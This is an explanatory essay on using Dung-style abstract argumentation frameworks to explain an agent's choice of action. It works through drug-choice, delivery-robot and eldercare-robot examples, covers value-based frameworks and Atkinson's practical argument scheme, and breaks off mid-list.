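# Explaining an agent's actions with abstract argumentation frameworks

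## What is an abstract argumentation framework?

An abstract argumentation framework is a mathematical model of conflict between reasons. It consists of a set of arguments and a relation that records which argument attacks which. A small family of rules then determines which arguments can be accepted together. Phan Minh Dung introduced the model in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). He wanted a general account of how people argue, and he showed that several existing formalisms for reasoning with incomplete information were special cases of his model. Researchers have since used these frameworks to explain the behaviour of agents, which are systems that choose between actions, such as robots or programs that recommend treatments.

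Suppose such a program recommends drug D1 for a patient, and the doctor wants an explanation. She may be asking why it chose D1, why it rejected D2, or why it preferred D1 to D2. A good answer to one of these questions can be a poor answer to another. For example, a list of D1's merits doesn't show whether D2 has the same merits. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020), a survey of explanation methods for systems that reason with symbols, similarly sorts explanations by the question they answer. It distinguishes "why this outcome?", "why not a different one?" and "how could I change the system to get a better outcome?".

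A simplified medical debate supplies the reasons. It comes from a retrospective that appeared 25 years after Dung's paper and reuses its title, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*:

- A: give D1, because the guidelines prescribe it for this illness.
- B: give D2, because a recent clinical trial found it more effective than D1.
- C: the trial does not rest on enough evidence, according to some experts.
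- D: the evidence is limited but sufficient, according to other experts.

A and B attack each other, C and D attack each other, and C attacks B. The definitions are easier to understand using smaller parts of this case.

### Attack, defence and extensions

Formally, a framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a set of ordered pairs of those arguments. If (X, Y) is in attacks, then X attacks Y. X can attack Y without Y attacking X. A framework can be drawn as a graph, with arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows. In Dung's model, every attack succeeds. In later versions, preferences or values can cancel some attacks, and those that remain are called defeats.

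We can leave D out for now and suppose that the attack between the two drugs runs only from B to A, because the guidelines predate the trial and contain nothing against it. This gives a chain of three arguments in which C attacks B and B attacks A.

A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member. In the chain, {A, C} is conflict-free, but {A, B} and {B, C} are not. This condition is too weak on its own, because {B} is also conflict-free even though C attacks B and nothing in {B} attacks C.

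A set S *defends* an argument X if, for every argument that attacks X, some member of S attacks that argument. Dung calls X "acceptable with respect to" S. A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. The chain's three admissible sets are the empty set, which has no members to defend; {C}, because nothing attacks C; and {A, C}, because C attacks B, which attacks A. The set {A} is not admissible because A does not attack B.

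Admissibility still allows a good deal of abstention. The set {C} defends A but does not contain it. Dung therefore picks out particular admissible sets, called extensions, and a rule for picking them out is called a semantics. His paper has four:

- A *complete extension* is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
- The *grounded extension* is the smallest complete extension. Every framework has exactly one.
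- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that cannot grow any further without losing admissibility. Every framework has at least one and may have several.
- A *stable extension* is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. A framework may have one, several or none.

These definitions remain in current use: *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* (2026) defines complete, preferred and stable extensions in the same way.

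Every stable extension is preferred, and every preferred extension is complete. The second fact follows from Dung's Fundamental Lemma: if an admissible set S defends an argument X, then S with X added is still admissible. Adding X could break admissibility only by introducing a conflict. If a member of S attacks X, then S must attack that member to defend X, which contradicts S being conflict-free. If X attacks a member of S or itself, then S must attack X to defend the argument X attacks, which leads to the same contradiction. An admissible set that defends an argument outside itself can therefore be enlarged and remain admissible. A preferred extension is a maximal admissible set, so it already contains every argument it defends.

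### Computing the grounded extension

The grounded extension has a step-by-step construction. Dung defines the *characteristic function* F, which takes a set of arguments S and returns all the arguments that S defends:

F(S) = {X : S defends X}

A complete extension is a conflict-free set S for which F(S) = S, and the grounded extension is the smallest such set. We can find it in a finite framework by starting from the empty set and applying F repeatedly until the set stops changing. The calculation for the chain is as follows.

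1. F(∅) = {C}. The empty set attacks nothing, so it defends only arguments that have no attackers. B attacks A and C attacks B, which leaves C.
2. F({C}) = {A, C}. C still has no attackers. The only attacker of A is B, and C attacks B.
3. F({A, C}) = {A, C}. B stays out, because no member of the set attacks C. The calculation has reached a fixed point.

The sets can only grow from one step to the next, because a larger set defends everything that a smaller one does. With finitely many arguments the process has to stop.

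The return of A at the second step is called *reinstatement*. B alone would have removed A, but C restores A by removing B, even though C contains no recommendation about D1. Dung introduces the idea with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". His opening example is similar. Two speakers from countries at war each blame the other's government for blocking negotiations by refusing recognition, until one of them adds a further charge that the other leaves unanswered. The first two arguments attack each other, but the unanswered third still determines which of them is accepted.

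This is already a rudimentary explanation. The agent chooses D1 because the guidelines prescribe it and the trial that seemed to override them rests on too little evidence. It rejects D2 because the trial was the only reason for it. The calculation also shows that A depends on C, since A enters only after C. *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, a handbook chapter by Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, describes the grounded extension as containing exactly those arguments whose defence is "rooted" in arguments that nothing attacks, so no argument gets in by defending only itself.

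In the chain, all four semantics give the same answer, {A, C}. Dung proves that the four semantics always agree when there is no infinite sequence of arguments in which each attacks the one before. A finite framework meets this condition exactly when its graph has no cycles, so its semantics can differ only if the graph has a cycle.

### Where the semantics come apart

The smallest interesting cycle is a mutual attack. If the framework contains only A (the guidelines) and B (the trial), and each attacks the other, then F(∅) is empty because both arguments have an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty too. But {A} is admissible, since A attacks its only attacker, and so is {B}. Neither set can be enlarged and stay admissible, so the framework has two preferred extensions, {A} and {B}, and both are stable. Dung's version is the "Nixon diamond", a standard example in the field. Nixon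 was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist, and a Quaker, which suggests that he was.

An argument can be missing from an extension for two different reasons, and the extension alone doesn't show which one applies. Caminada, in *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation*, distinguishes them by giving each argument one of three labels. An argument is "in" exactly when all its attackers are out, "out" exactly when at least one attacker is in, and otherwise "undecided". The labellings that follow these rules correspond one to one with the complete extensions. In the chain, B is out because the accepted argument C attacks it. In the mutual attack, B is undecided under the grounded extension, which contains no argument from either side. Someone who asks "why not D2?" should therefore get a different answer in each case.

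A cycle of three arguments gives yet another result. Suppose P attacks Q, Q attacks R, and R attacks P. Any two of them conflict, so a non-empty conflict-free set has one member. The set {P} is not admissible, because R attacks P and the only argument that attacks R is Q, which P attacks. As Baroni and colleagues put it, every argument in the cycle attacks the one that would defend it. By symmetry, {Q} and {R} are not admissible either. The empty set is therefore the only admissible set, and so the only complete, grounded and preferred extension. No stable extension exists, since each one-member set leaves another argument unattacked, as {P} does with R, and the empty set attacks nothing.

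Dung argues that a framework can lack a stable extension without having been built wrongly. He gives the example of a matching problem in which three people are in a love triangle: the first prefers the second to everyone else, the second prefers the third, and the third prefers the first. Whichever two pair up, one of them would rather be with the person left out, who would also prefer that pairing. No stable arrangement exists, so the framework correctly has no stable extension.

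| Framework | Complete | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: C attacks B, B attacks A | {A, C} | {A, C} | {A, C} | {A, C} |
| Mutual attack: A and B | ∅, {A}, {B} | ∅ | {A}, {B} | {A}, {B} |
| Cycle of three: P, Q, R | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | none |
| Full drug case: A, B, C, D | ∅, {A}, {D}, {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, D} | ∅ | {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, D} | {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, D} |

### Sceptical and credulous acceptance

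When a framework has several extensions, "accepted" needs a further definition. An argument is *sceptically accepted* under a given semantics if it belongs to every extension, and *credulously accepted* if it belongs to at least one. In the mutual attack, under preferred semantics, A and B are each credulously accepted and neither is sceptically accepted, so either drug can be defended, but not both together. On these definitions, every sceptically accepted argument is also credulously accepted, provided there is at least one extension, though some authors reserve "credulous" for arguments that are in some extensions but not all.

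The proviso matters in the cycle of three. Under preferred semantics the only extension is empty, so no argument is accepted, sceptically or credulously. Under stable semantics there are no extensions, so every argument trivially belongs to all of them, and the definition read literally would make P, Q and R sceptically accepted. *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (Borg and Bex, 2020) avoids this result by defining both kinds of acceptance only where at least one extension exists. *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory* (2018) also avoids it, by stipulating that without a stable extension no argument is sceptically or credulously justified under stable semantics.

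Rejection also has two strengths, but here the credulous form is the stronger one. For Borg and Bex, an argument is credulously non-accepted if it is in no extension, and sceptically non-accepted if at least one extension lacks it. An explanation of a rejected action has to make clear which is meant, for example whether every defensible position leaves out D2 or at least one does.

In the full drug case, all four arguments are credulously accepted under preferred semantics and none is sceptically accepted. A, the argument for D1, is in two of the three preferred extensions. In {A, C}, it is accepted together with the doubts about the trial. In {A, D}, the trial's evidence is accepted as good enough, but A is still accepted because it attacks B directly. Both extensions therefore support D1, but they give incompatible accounts of the evidence.

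An argument can be sceptically accepted under preferred semantics without being in the grounded extension. The grounded extension contains exactly the arguments that are in every *complete* extension, but preferred semantics can consider fewer extensions and so accept more arguments. Baroni and colleagues show this with a framework of four arguments, which the drug case can illustrate. A and B attack each other as before. Both attack E, a reason to send the patient home without medication, and E attacks M, a reason to keep the patient in for monitoring. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. The preferred extensions are {A, M} and {B, M}. M is therefore accepted whichever drug the patient gets, but no single chain of reasons supports it in both extensions.

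### What "abstract" means

None of these calculations used the fact that A concerns guidelines or that C concerns evidence. Dung calls an argument "an abstract entity whose role is solely determined by its relations to other arguments", and the framework does not represent an argument's premises, its conclusion, or whether it is about what to do or what is the case. The retrospective compares the drug debate with one about vegetarian diets and one about vaccination programmes. All three have four arguments and the same pattern of attacks, so they have the same extensions. "A is accepted because it attacks B" is equally true of each, and a doctor can learn nothing from it without knowing what A and B stand for.

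An explanation must therefore get its informative content from what the nodes contain. Baroni and colleagues place the abstract theory as the middle step of three. Someone first builds the arguments and attacks from a body of knowledge, then computes the extensions, then draws conclusions from them. They warn that treating the middle step as self-sufficient is an oversimplification. Decisions also need the outer steps. *Revising option status in argument-based decision systems* (Amgoud and Vesic, 2012) describes a procedure that builds arguments for and against each option, evaluates them, uses the results to give every option a status, and only then ranks the options. Computing the extensions does not correct errors made while building the arguments. If nobody had entered C in the chain, the grounded extension would have been {B}, and the same method would have produced an equally tidy explanation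 for giving D2.

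## How do reasons for and against an action become arguments and defeats?

One way to build the arguments and attacks is to start with a template for proposing an action. Any proposal in this form relies on several assumptions, and each raises a question that can become an objection.

### A scheme for practical arguments

Such a template is called an *argument scheme*. In a simple scheme for actions by the philosopher Douglas Walton, an agent has a goal, a certain action is sufficient to achieve it, and therefore the agent ought to take that action. The conclusion is presumptive, meaning that it stands until someone raises a *critical question* that has no good answer, such as whether the action is possible.

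In *What Should We Do?*, a doctoral thesis on how software agents can argue about action, Atkinson (2005) objected that "goal" covers too many different things. In her example, a traveller in Liverpool takes the 1.30 train to London, where a friend is about to leave for Australia. The traveller could say that she wants to be in London before 4.30, that she wants to see her friend before he goes, or that friendship requires it. Each justification leaves open different alternatives. If she only needs to be in London, she could drive. If she needs to see her friend, she could meet him at Heathrow Airport. If friendship is the point, a phone call and an apology might be enough.

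Atkinson therefore separates the goal into the situation that the action produces, the feature of that situation that the agent wants, and the value that makes it worth wanting. Her scheme has five elements, shown here for a robot that has to carry a parcel across a building:

- The circumstances R: the floor on the short route is wet.
- The action A: take the long route.
- The new circumstances S: the robot reaches the recipient along dry corridors.
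- The goal G: the robot does not slip.
- The value V: safety.

The argument holds only if four statements are true: R is the case, doing A in R results in S, G is true in S, and G promotes V. Atkinson uses the same form to propose a future action and to justify a past one, so it suits explaining actions as well as choosing them.

### From questions to attacks

Atkinson attaches sixteen critical questions to the scheme. Four concern whether the four statements are true, and the rest concern alternatives, side effects, lost opportunities, and whether each element is possible or legitimate. An unfavourable answer becomes an attack on the original argument. She sorts the attacks by whether settling them requires finding out what is true, deciding what is best, or agreeing on how to represent the problem.

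| Critical question about | Possible objection to the long route | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | The short route is not wet | What is true |
| Consequences | The long route is wet too | What is true |
| Goal | A robot can slip in a dry corridor | Representation |
| Value | Avoiding a slip makes nobody safer | What is true |
| Alternatives | Driving slowly on the short route would also avoid a slip | What is best |
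| Side effects | The parcel would be late | What is best |
| Other benefits | The long route is also quieter | What is best |
| Lost opportunities | The robot could not make its next delivery | What is best |
| Possibility of the action | A locked door blocks the long route | What is true |
| Legitimacy of the value | The safety of a machine is not worth promoting | Representation |

An objector can raise most of the sixteen questions in more or less detail. For example, someone who denies that the long route leads along dry corridors may also say where it does lead and which value suffers as a result. Counting all these variants, there are 34 attacks.

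Some of these attacks don't challenge the recommended action. For example, the fact that the long route is also quieter is no reason against taking it, but Atkinson notes that such a point matters when people are discussing the motive for an action. The motive can be the main issue in an explanation, because a robot can take the right route for a reason other than the stated one.

As Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain in *Value-based Argumentation* (2021), the scheme later gained a seventeenth question: could other agents' actions change the result? For instance, a cleaner might start mopping the long route. They also define the scheme over a *transition system*, a map of possible states and the moves between them. Each move is a joint action, made up of one action by each agent, and is labelled with whether it promotes, demotes or does not affect each value. A program can then use the map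 to answer many of the critical questions. It checks an action's consequences by following the move from the current state and comparing the resulting state with the one predicted in the argument. *States, goals and values* extends this approach to also record disagreements between agents about what counts as fulfilling a goal.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate the method with a farmer who has to ferry a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river, one at a time. If he leaves them unattended, the dog will eat the chicken or the chicken will eat the seeds. He ranks keeping his possessions above making progress, and progress above the dog's company. He takes the chicken first, because no other move promotes a value without demoting a more important one. Later he could make progress with either the seeds or the dog, and he takes the dog for its company.

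The farmer gets everything across by looking only one move ahead, but many problems require looking further. In *Taking the Long View*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon acknowledge that the original scheme considers only the state immediately after the action, and they add schemes for reasons that arise later.

### Questioning a whole plan

*Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2021) applies the same method to a sequence of actions. An automated planner starts from a description of the initial state, the goals, and the preconditions and effects of each action. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when that action is performed and the goals hold at the end. Mahesar and Parsons give schemes for explaining why an action is possible, how a state comes about, how an action achieves a goal, and why the plan as a whole solves the problem. Each scheme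 has a critical question about whether what it explains is possible.

In their example, block A is on B, B is on C, and C is on the table. The goal is to have C on A, with A and B on the table. The planner proposes to unstack A from B, unstack B from C, and stack C on A. The user asks whether this plan can be a solution, and the planner replies with a plan argument that traces the states from start to finish. The user then asks whether A can be unstacked from B. The planner replies that A is on B and has nothing on top of it, which are the only preconditions, and the user has no further questions.

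These exchanges form a chain like the one in the drug case. The argument about unstacking attacks the user's second question, which attacks the plan argument, which attacks the opening question. Nothing attacks the argument about unstacking, so it is in the grounded extension, along with the plan argument, which it reinstates.

Mahesar and Parsons state the general result that the plan argument is in the grounded extension exactly when the plan is valid. This result requires a separate question for each step of the plan. An argument that an action is possible relies on the state before it, and an argument for a state relies on the action that produced it. If one node stood for all questions about actions and another for all questions about states, these arguments and questions would form a cycle, every node in the framework would have an attacker, and the grounded extension would be empty.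 With separate nodes, the questions lead back step by step to the initial state, which Mahesar and Parsons assume the user already accepts.

A plan that survives this questioning would work, but another plan might work better. None of the four questions concerns alternatives, side effects or values, and Mahesar and Parsons leave contrastive explanations to future work. To explain why a robot chose one workable route over another, we need to represent how the two routes compete.

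### Why some attacks run in both directions

*Long* is the robot's argument for taking the long route. *Short* is the argument that it should take the short route because the parcel would then arrive on time, which promotes punctuality. The robot cannot take both routes, so each argument supports an alternative to the other's action, and the two arguments attack each other.

If a new sensor reading shows that the floor has dried, this gives an epistemic argument, *Dry*, which attacks *Long* by contradicting its premise that the floor is wet. *Long* contains no evidence for that premise, so it gives no reason to doubt the sensor and does not attack *Dry*. Anyone with evidence that the floor is still wet has to enter it as another epistemic argument, *Wet*. *Wet* and *Dry* attack each other because their claims are contradictory.

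Atkinson and Bench-Capon connect this difference to *direction of fit*, an idea from the philosopher John Searle. Beliefs about the present have to fit the one world that exists. People act to make the world fit their desires, and they can rationally disagree about which future is better. If the robot counted a desire for punctuality as evidence against a report of a wet floor, it would be engaging in wishful thinking.

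Ties should also be handled differently for actions and facts. If two routes are equally good, the robot may take either, but if the evidence about the floor is evenly balanced, it should not believe whichever report suits it. Prakken's *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning* therefore uses grounded semantics for facts and preferred semantics for actions.

### When an attack becomes a defeat

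Without any ranking of punctuality and safety, *Short* and *Long* produce two preferred extensions and no reason to choose between them. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), Bench-Capon uses values to decide which attacks succeed. A *value-based argumentation framework* has five components:

(AR, attacks, V, val, P)

AR and attacks are the arguments and attacks of Dung's model. V is a set of values, and val assigns one of them to each argument. P is a set of audiences, each of which ranks the values in its own order. For a given audience:

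a defeats b if and only if a attacks b and val(b) does not rank above val(a)

An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's, so it also succeeds if both arguments have the same value or the audience has no preference. After we delete the failed attacks, the arguments and the remaining defeats form an ordinary framework, and we can compute its extensions as before. In Bench-Capon's theory each argument has one value, and *Preference based argumentation* generalises the theory to arguments that promote several.

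Nobody should be able to dismiss a fact by preferring another value. Bench-Capon therefore treats *fact* as an extra value that every audience ranks first, so a preference for another value cannot cancel an attack from a factual argument.

An audience that ranks all the values has exactly one preferred extension if no cycle consists entirely of arguments with the same value. Any cycle with more than one value contains an attack by an argument with a lower-ranked value on one with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. Dung's semantics all give the same single extension for a finite framework without cycles.

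An argument is *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it, and *subjectively acceptable* if at least one does. If the argument for an action is objectively acceptable, the agent's priorities made no difference to whether it survived. Checking this can take a lot of computation. Four values have 24 possible orders and five have 120, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that no efficient method is known for the general case, although computing the result for a single audience is easy.

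It also matters whose ranking of values we use. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that in persuasion the person being persuaded determines the ranking, because people accept an argument only if it succeeds on their own ranking. But to explain why the robot took the long route, we have to use the ranking that guided the robot. Someone may understand that explanation and still think the robot has the wrong priorities.

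### The delivery robot under two value orders

We begin with only *Short* and *Long*, which attack each other. If safety ranks above punctuality, *Short*'s attack on *Long* fails because *Long* has the more important value, while *Long*'s attack on *Short* succeeds. *Long* has no defeater, so the grounded extension is {*Long*} and the robot takes the long route. If punctuality ranks above safety, the grounded extension is {*Short*}. The arguments and attacks are the same in both cases, so the explanation has to include the ranking.

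When we add *Dry*, it defeats *Long* under either order, because fact ranks above safety. For the robot that puts safety first, the calculation is:

1. F(∅) = {*Dry*}. *Long* still defeats *Short*, and *Dry* defeats *Long*.
2. F({*Dry*}) = {*Dry*, *Short*}. *Dry* defends *Short* by defeating *Long*.
3. F({*Dry*, *Short*}) = {*Dry*, *Short*}. The calculation has reached a fixed point.

For the robot that puts punctuality first, nothing defeats *Short*, even before the floor dries. *Dry* and *Short* both enter the extension at the first step, and the result is again {*Dry*, *Short*}.

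| Value order | Before *Dry* | After *Dry* |
|---|---|---|
| Safety above punctuality | {*Long*} | {*Dry*, *Short*} |
| Punctuality above safety | {*Short*} | {*Dry*, *Short*} |
| No ranking of the two | {*Short*} or {*Long*} | {*Dry*, *Short*} |

With *Dry* in the framework, *Short* is objectively acceptable. The two robots now take the same route and have the same extension, but they need different explanations. The safety-first robot takes the short route because the floor has dried. The punctuality-first robot would have taken it anyway, so an explanation that cites the dry floor would make it look more careful than it is. To tell the two cases apart, we have to look at which defeats *Short* needed a defence against, as well as at the extension.

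If we also add *Wet*, the value order no longer settles every conflict, because *Wet* and *Dry* both have the value fact and so defeat each other. The safety-first robot then has two preferred extensions, {*Dry*, *Short*} and {*Wet*, *Long*}, while the punctuality-first robot accepts *Short* in both of its extensions. Bench-Capon suggests resolving factual disputes before trying to persuade anyone with value-based arguments. Similarly, the agent in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments About Action* represents the problem, then resolves its uncertainties about its situation before choosing an action.

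### A fault in deleting attacks

Deleting a failed attack can remove the only record of a conflict. If argument a attacks argument b, b does not attack a, and b has the more important value, then no defeat remains between them and both can end up in the same extension.

This happens in Bench-Capon's own main example. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic, who is out. There are four arguments:

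- *Necessity*, based on life: Hal may use someone else's property to save his life.
- *Property*, based on property: it is wrong to infringe another person's property rights. This attacks *Necessity*.
- *Compensation*, based on property: if Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. This attacks *Property*.
- *Poverty*, based on life: nobody should die because they are too poor to pay, so compensation should not be a condition. This attacks *Compensation*.

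Suppose that life ranks above property. *Property*'s attack on *Necessity* then fails. *Poverty* defeats *Compensation*, which leaves *Property* without an accepted defeater. The accepted set is therefore {*Necessity*, *Property*, *Poverty*}.

Bench-Capon allows this deliberately. His definition of conflict-freeness for an audience permits an attack inside the set if the audience prefers the target's value to the attacker's, and he describes such an attacker as accepted but unable to defeat its target. Whether this is a fault depends on the content of the arguments. The set is coherent if *Property* means that Hal's act has a moral cost, and an explanation can then include both the cost and the reason that outweighed it. But if *Property* means that Hal must not take the insulin, the set both permits and forbids the same act.

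One repair is to keep every one-way attack and use values only to decide between arguments that attack each other. All three attacks in the example then succeed. *Poverty* defeats *Compensation*, and *Property* defeats *Necessity*, so the accepted set is {*Property*, *Poverty*}. This set is consistent, but *Necessity* is now defeated by a less important objection, despite the importance of life.

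In separate work on preferences, Amgoud and Vesic reverse the failed attack instead. *Necessity* then defeats *Property*, and the extension is {*Necessity*, *Poverty*}. Reversing the attack removes the contradiction, respects the ranking, and gives an explainer a clear reason for rejecting *Property*. It also adds a defeat that the original framework did not contain, so it makes most sense where the more important consideration actually counts against the objection.

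Another repair deletes the failed attack when computing defence but keeps it when testing whether a set is conflict-free. In Hal's case, this produces two maximal admissible sets, {*Necessity*, *Poverty*} and {*Property*, *Poverty*}. Each defends an argument that it cannot contain without conflict. Dung's Fundamental Lemma therefore fails, and the framework has no complete or grounded extension. The usual semantics can work with this repair only with further restrictions on how arguments and preferences fit together.

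The robot example avoids the problem because a ranking can cancel only one of the two attacks between *Short* and *Long*, and can never cancel the attack by *Dry*. The problem can return when an action has side effects. Suppose the short route would wake people, and we add this objection as an argument based on quiet that attacks *Short* but is not attacked by it. If punctuality ranks above quiet, the attack is cancelled and both arguments are accepted. This is harmless if the objection is only that the route is noisy, but contradictory if its conclusion is that the robot should not take that route.

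### Arguing about priorities

In a value-based framework, the ranking of values is an input, so the framework contains no argument that explains to the recipient why safety matters more than punctuality. Kakas and Moraïtis (2003), in *Argumentation Based Decision Making for Autonomous Agents*, make the priorities themselves subject to argument. Their agents have three levels of rules. Decision rules concern what to do, role priorities rank the decision rules according to the relationships between the agents, and context priorities rank the role priorities in particular circumstances. An argument is a set of rules that supports a conclusion, and it attacks another argument if their conclusions are contrary and its rules are at least as strong as the other's.

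Kakas and Moraïtis describe an employee who has an object that a colleague wants. One decision rule favours handing it over on request, and another favours keeping it if the employee needs it. The outcome changes as she learns more:

1. She does not need the object. No argument supports keeping it, so she hands it over.
2. She does need it, and the colleague works for a competing department. A role priority ranks her own need above a competitor's request, so she keeps it.
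3. She learns that the colleague outranks her. Another role priority ranks a superior's request above her own need. The two priorities conflict, and she can defend either decision.
4. She learns that the object is for a project that they share. A context priority now favours the rule about superiors, so she hands it over.

An explanation can continue if the recipient asks why one reason outweighed another. The employee hands over the object because of the request. The request outweighs her own need because it comes from a superior, and the rule about superiors takes precedence because of the shared project. Similarly, a delivery robot could have a general priority for safety and a context priority that favours speed when the parcel is urgent medicine. The explanation ends at the top-level rules because no further rules justify them.

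The agents can also reason when information is missing. If the employee does not know whether the departments compete, she can build a conditional argument for keeping the object that assumes they do. Kakas and Moraïtis call such an assumption supporting information, and the agent can try to confirm it by observing or asking. An explanation can then include the unverified assumption on which the decision depends.

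### Comparing options after the arguments

Amgoud and Prade (2009), in *Using Arguments for Making and Explaining Decisions*, instead evaluate the arguments first and then compare the options, as in the procedure by Amgoud and Vesic in the previous section. They compare the options by applying a separate decision rule to the arguments that survived. Some decision rules use only the reasons for each option or only the reasons against, and others use both or combine them into a single assessment.

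For the robot, the first stage could accept both that the short route is faster and that the long route is safer while the floor is wet. These claims are compatible, so neither has to attack the other. The second stage compares the routes. A rule that prioritizes the most important value selects the long route if that value is safety. A rule that counts reasons gives a tie, with one reason for each route, and needs a tie-breaker. When the floor dries, the first stage no longer accepts the reason for the long route, and both rules select the short route.

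This design makes it easy to acknowledge that a rejected option had something in its favour, but the extension no longer determines the decision by itself. While the floor is wet, the accepted arguments are the same whichever value ranks first and whichever decision rule the robot uses. A recipient who sees only those arguments learns that one route is faster and the other safer, but not why the robot chose one over the other. The explanation therefore has to include the decision rule and any ranking that the rule uses.

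## How does a care robot's framework explain its choice of action?

Somebody wrote down the delivery robot's reasons by hand. When a robot has learned its priorities from examples, its designers have to extract the reasons before they can put them in a framework. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, do this for a robot that assists an elderly person. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, describe both a simulated and a physical version of the robot. It has six possible actions:

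- *Charge*: recharge the battery.
- *Remind*: tell the patient that it is time for medication, and bring it.
- *Engage*: interact with a patient who has not moved for some time.
- *Warn*: tell a patient who refuses medication or does not respond that the robot will notify an overseer.
- *Notify*: contact the overseer.
- *Seek task*: return to a waiting position when there is nothing to do.

The robot is a *value-driven agent*, which ranks its actions by how they satisfy or violate seven ethical duties and takes the top one. It first turns its sensor data and initial instructions into ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether the battery is low. A decision tree, which is a branching series of tests on these perceptions, then scores each action on each duty. Finally, the robot uses a *principle* of ten clauses to compare the actions in pairs and sort them.

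### Scoring the actions

In the main example, it is time for medication, the robot has reminded the patient, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. The other six perceptions are false, so the robot has not yet given a warning. The decision tree produces these scores:

| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
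| Maintain readiness | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Minimise harm | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Do good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Prevent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A positive score means the action satisfies the duty, and a negative score means it violates the duty. A score of 2 or −2 is stronger than 1 or −1. Warning satisfies the duty to minimise harm but violates the duties to do good and to respect autonomy. Notifying the overseer has the same scores, except that it violates the duty to respect autonomy more strongly.

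Liao and colleagues use the principle to decide which duties matter most in each comparison, and do not assume that the duties have equal or fixed weights. Adding up each column would leave charging, warning and seeking a task tied at −1, and would count a point of readiness the same as a point of harm.

### Learning the principle

Each clause of the principle is a list of seven lower bounds, one for each duty. To compare two actions, the robot subtracts the second action's scores from the first action's. If all seven differences meet the lower bounds of at least one clause, the first action ranks above the second.

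A program learns the bounds from ethicists' judgements about pairs of actions. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents this program and illustrates it with a car that may take control from its driver. The first two cases involve the duties to prevent a collision, stay in lane and respect the driver's autonomy.

1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The ethicist judges that the car should leave the driver in control. Subtracting the scores for taking control from the scores for leaving it gives (0, 0, 2). The program also records the reverse, (0, 0, −2), as a case that the principle must not cover.
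2. The program starts with a clause that has the lowest possible bounds, (−2, −2, −2), and so covers every case. It raises the bound on autonomy to −1, which is enough to exclude the reverse case.
3. Another driver weaves in and out of lane with nothing ahead. The ethicist now judges that the car should take control, which gives (0, 2, −2). Any single clause that covered both judgements would also cover the reverse of the first one. The program therefore ends up with two clauses, (−2, −1, −1) and (−2, 1, −2).

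The program raises the bounds only as far as it must to exclude the reverse cases, so the resulting clauses apply to many comparisons that no ethicist has judged. Anderson and Anderson call the program's verdicts on those comparisons provisional.

The care robot's ten clauses are:

| Clause | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Minimise harm | Do good | Minimise non-interaction | Respect autonomy | Prevent immobility |
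|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| u2 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| u3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| u7 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| u8 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| u9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u10 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −1 |

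A bound of −4 imposes no restriction, because two scores between −2 and 2 cannot differ by more than 4. Clause u7, for example, ranks one action above another if it is at least 1 better on harm, at most 1 worse on commitments, at most 2 worse on doing good, and no worse on immobility. The higher-ranked action can be worse by any amount on readiness, interaction or autonomy.

To compare warning with charging, we subtract charging's scores from warning's and get (0, −1, 2, 0, 0, −1, 0). Every number is at or above the corresponding bound in u7, so warning ranks above charging. No clause supports the reverse ranking. Comparing all six actions this way gives the order warn, notify, seek task, charge, engage, remind.

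### From scores to arguments

Liao and colleagues turn this ranking into a framework using *assumption-based argumentation*. In this method, an argument is a derivation of a conclusion from rules and, where needed, assumptions. An assumption is a statement that can be challenged by deriving its *contrary*. One argument attacks another if its conclusion is the contrary of one of the other's assumptions.

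The assumption v(warn) means that the ethical consequences of warning, as given by its column of scores, are acceptable. Its contrary is "not v(warn)". Charging, notifying and seeking a task have corresponding assumptions. *Remind* and *engage* have none, because Liao and colleagues include only actions that satisfy at least one duty.

There are two types of rule. An *action rule* recommends an action if its consequences are acceptable, as in "warn if v(warn)". A *principle rule* applies when a clause ranks one action above another. Since u7 ranks warning above charging, for example, there is a rule "not v(charge) if u7 and v(warn)". Liao and colleagues list four action rules and six principle rules, and each produces one argument:

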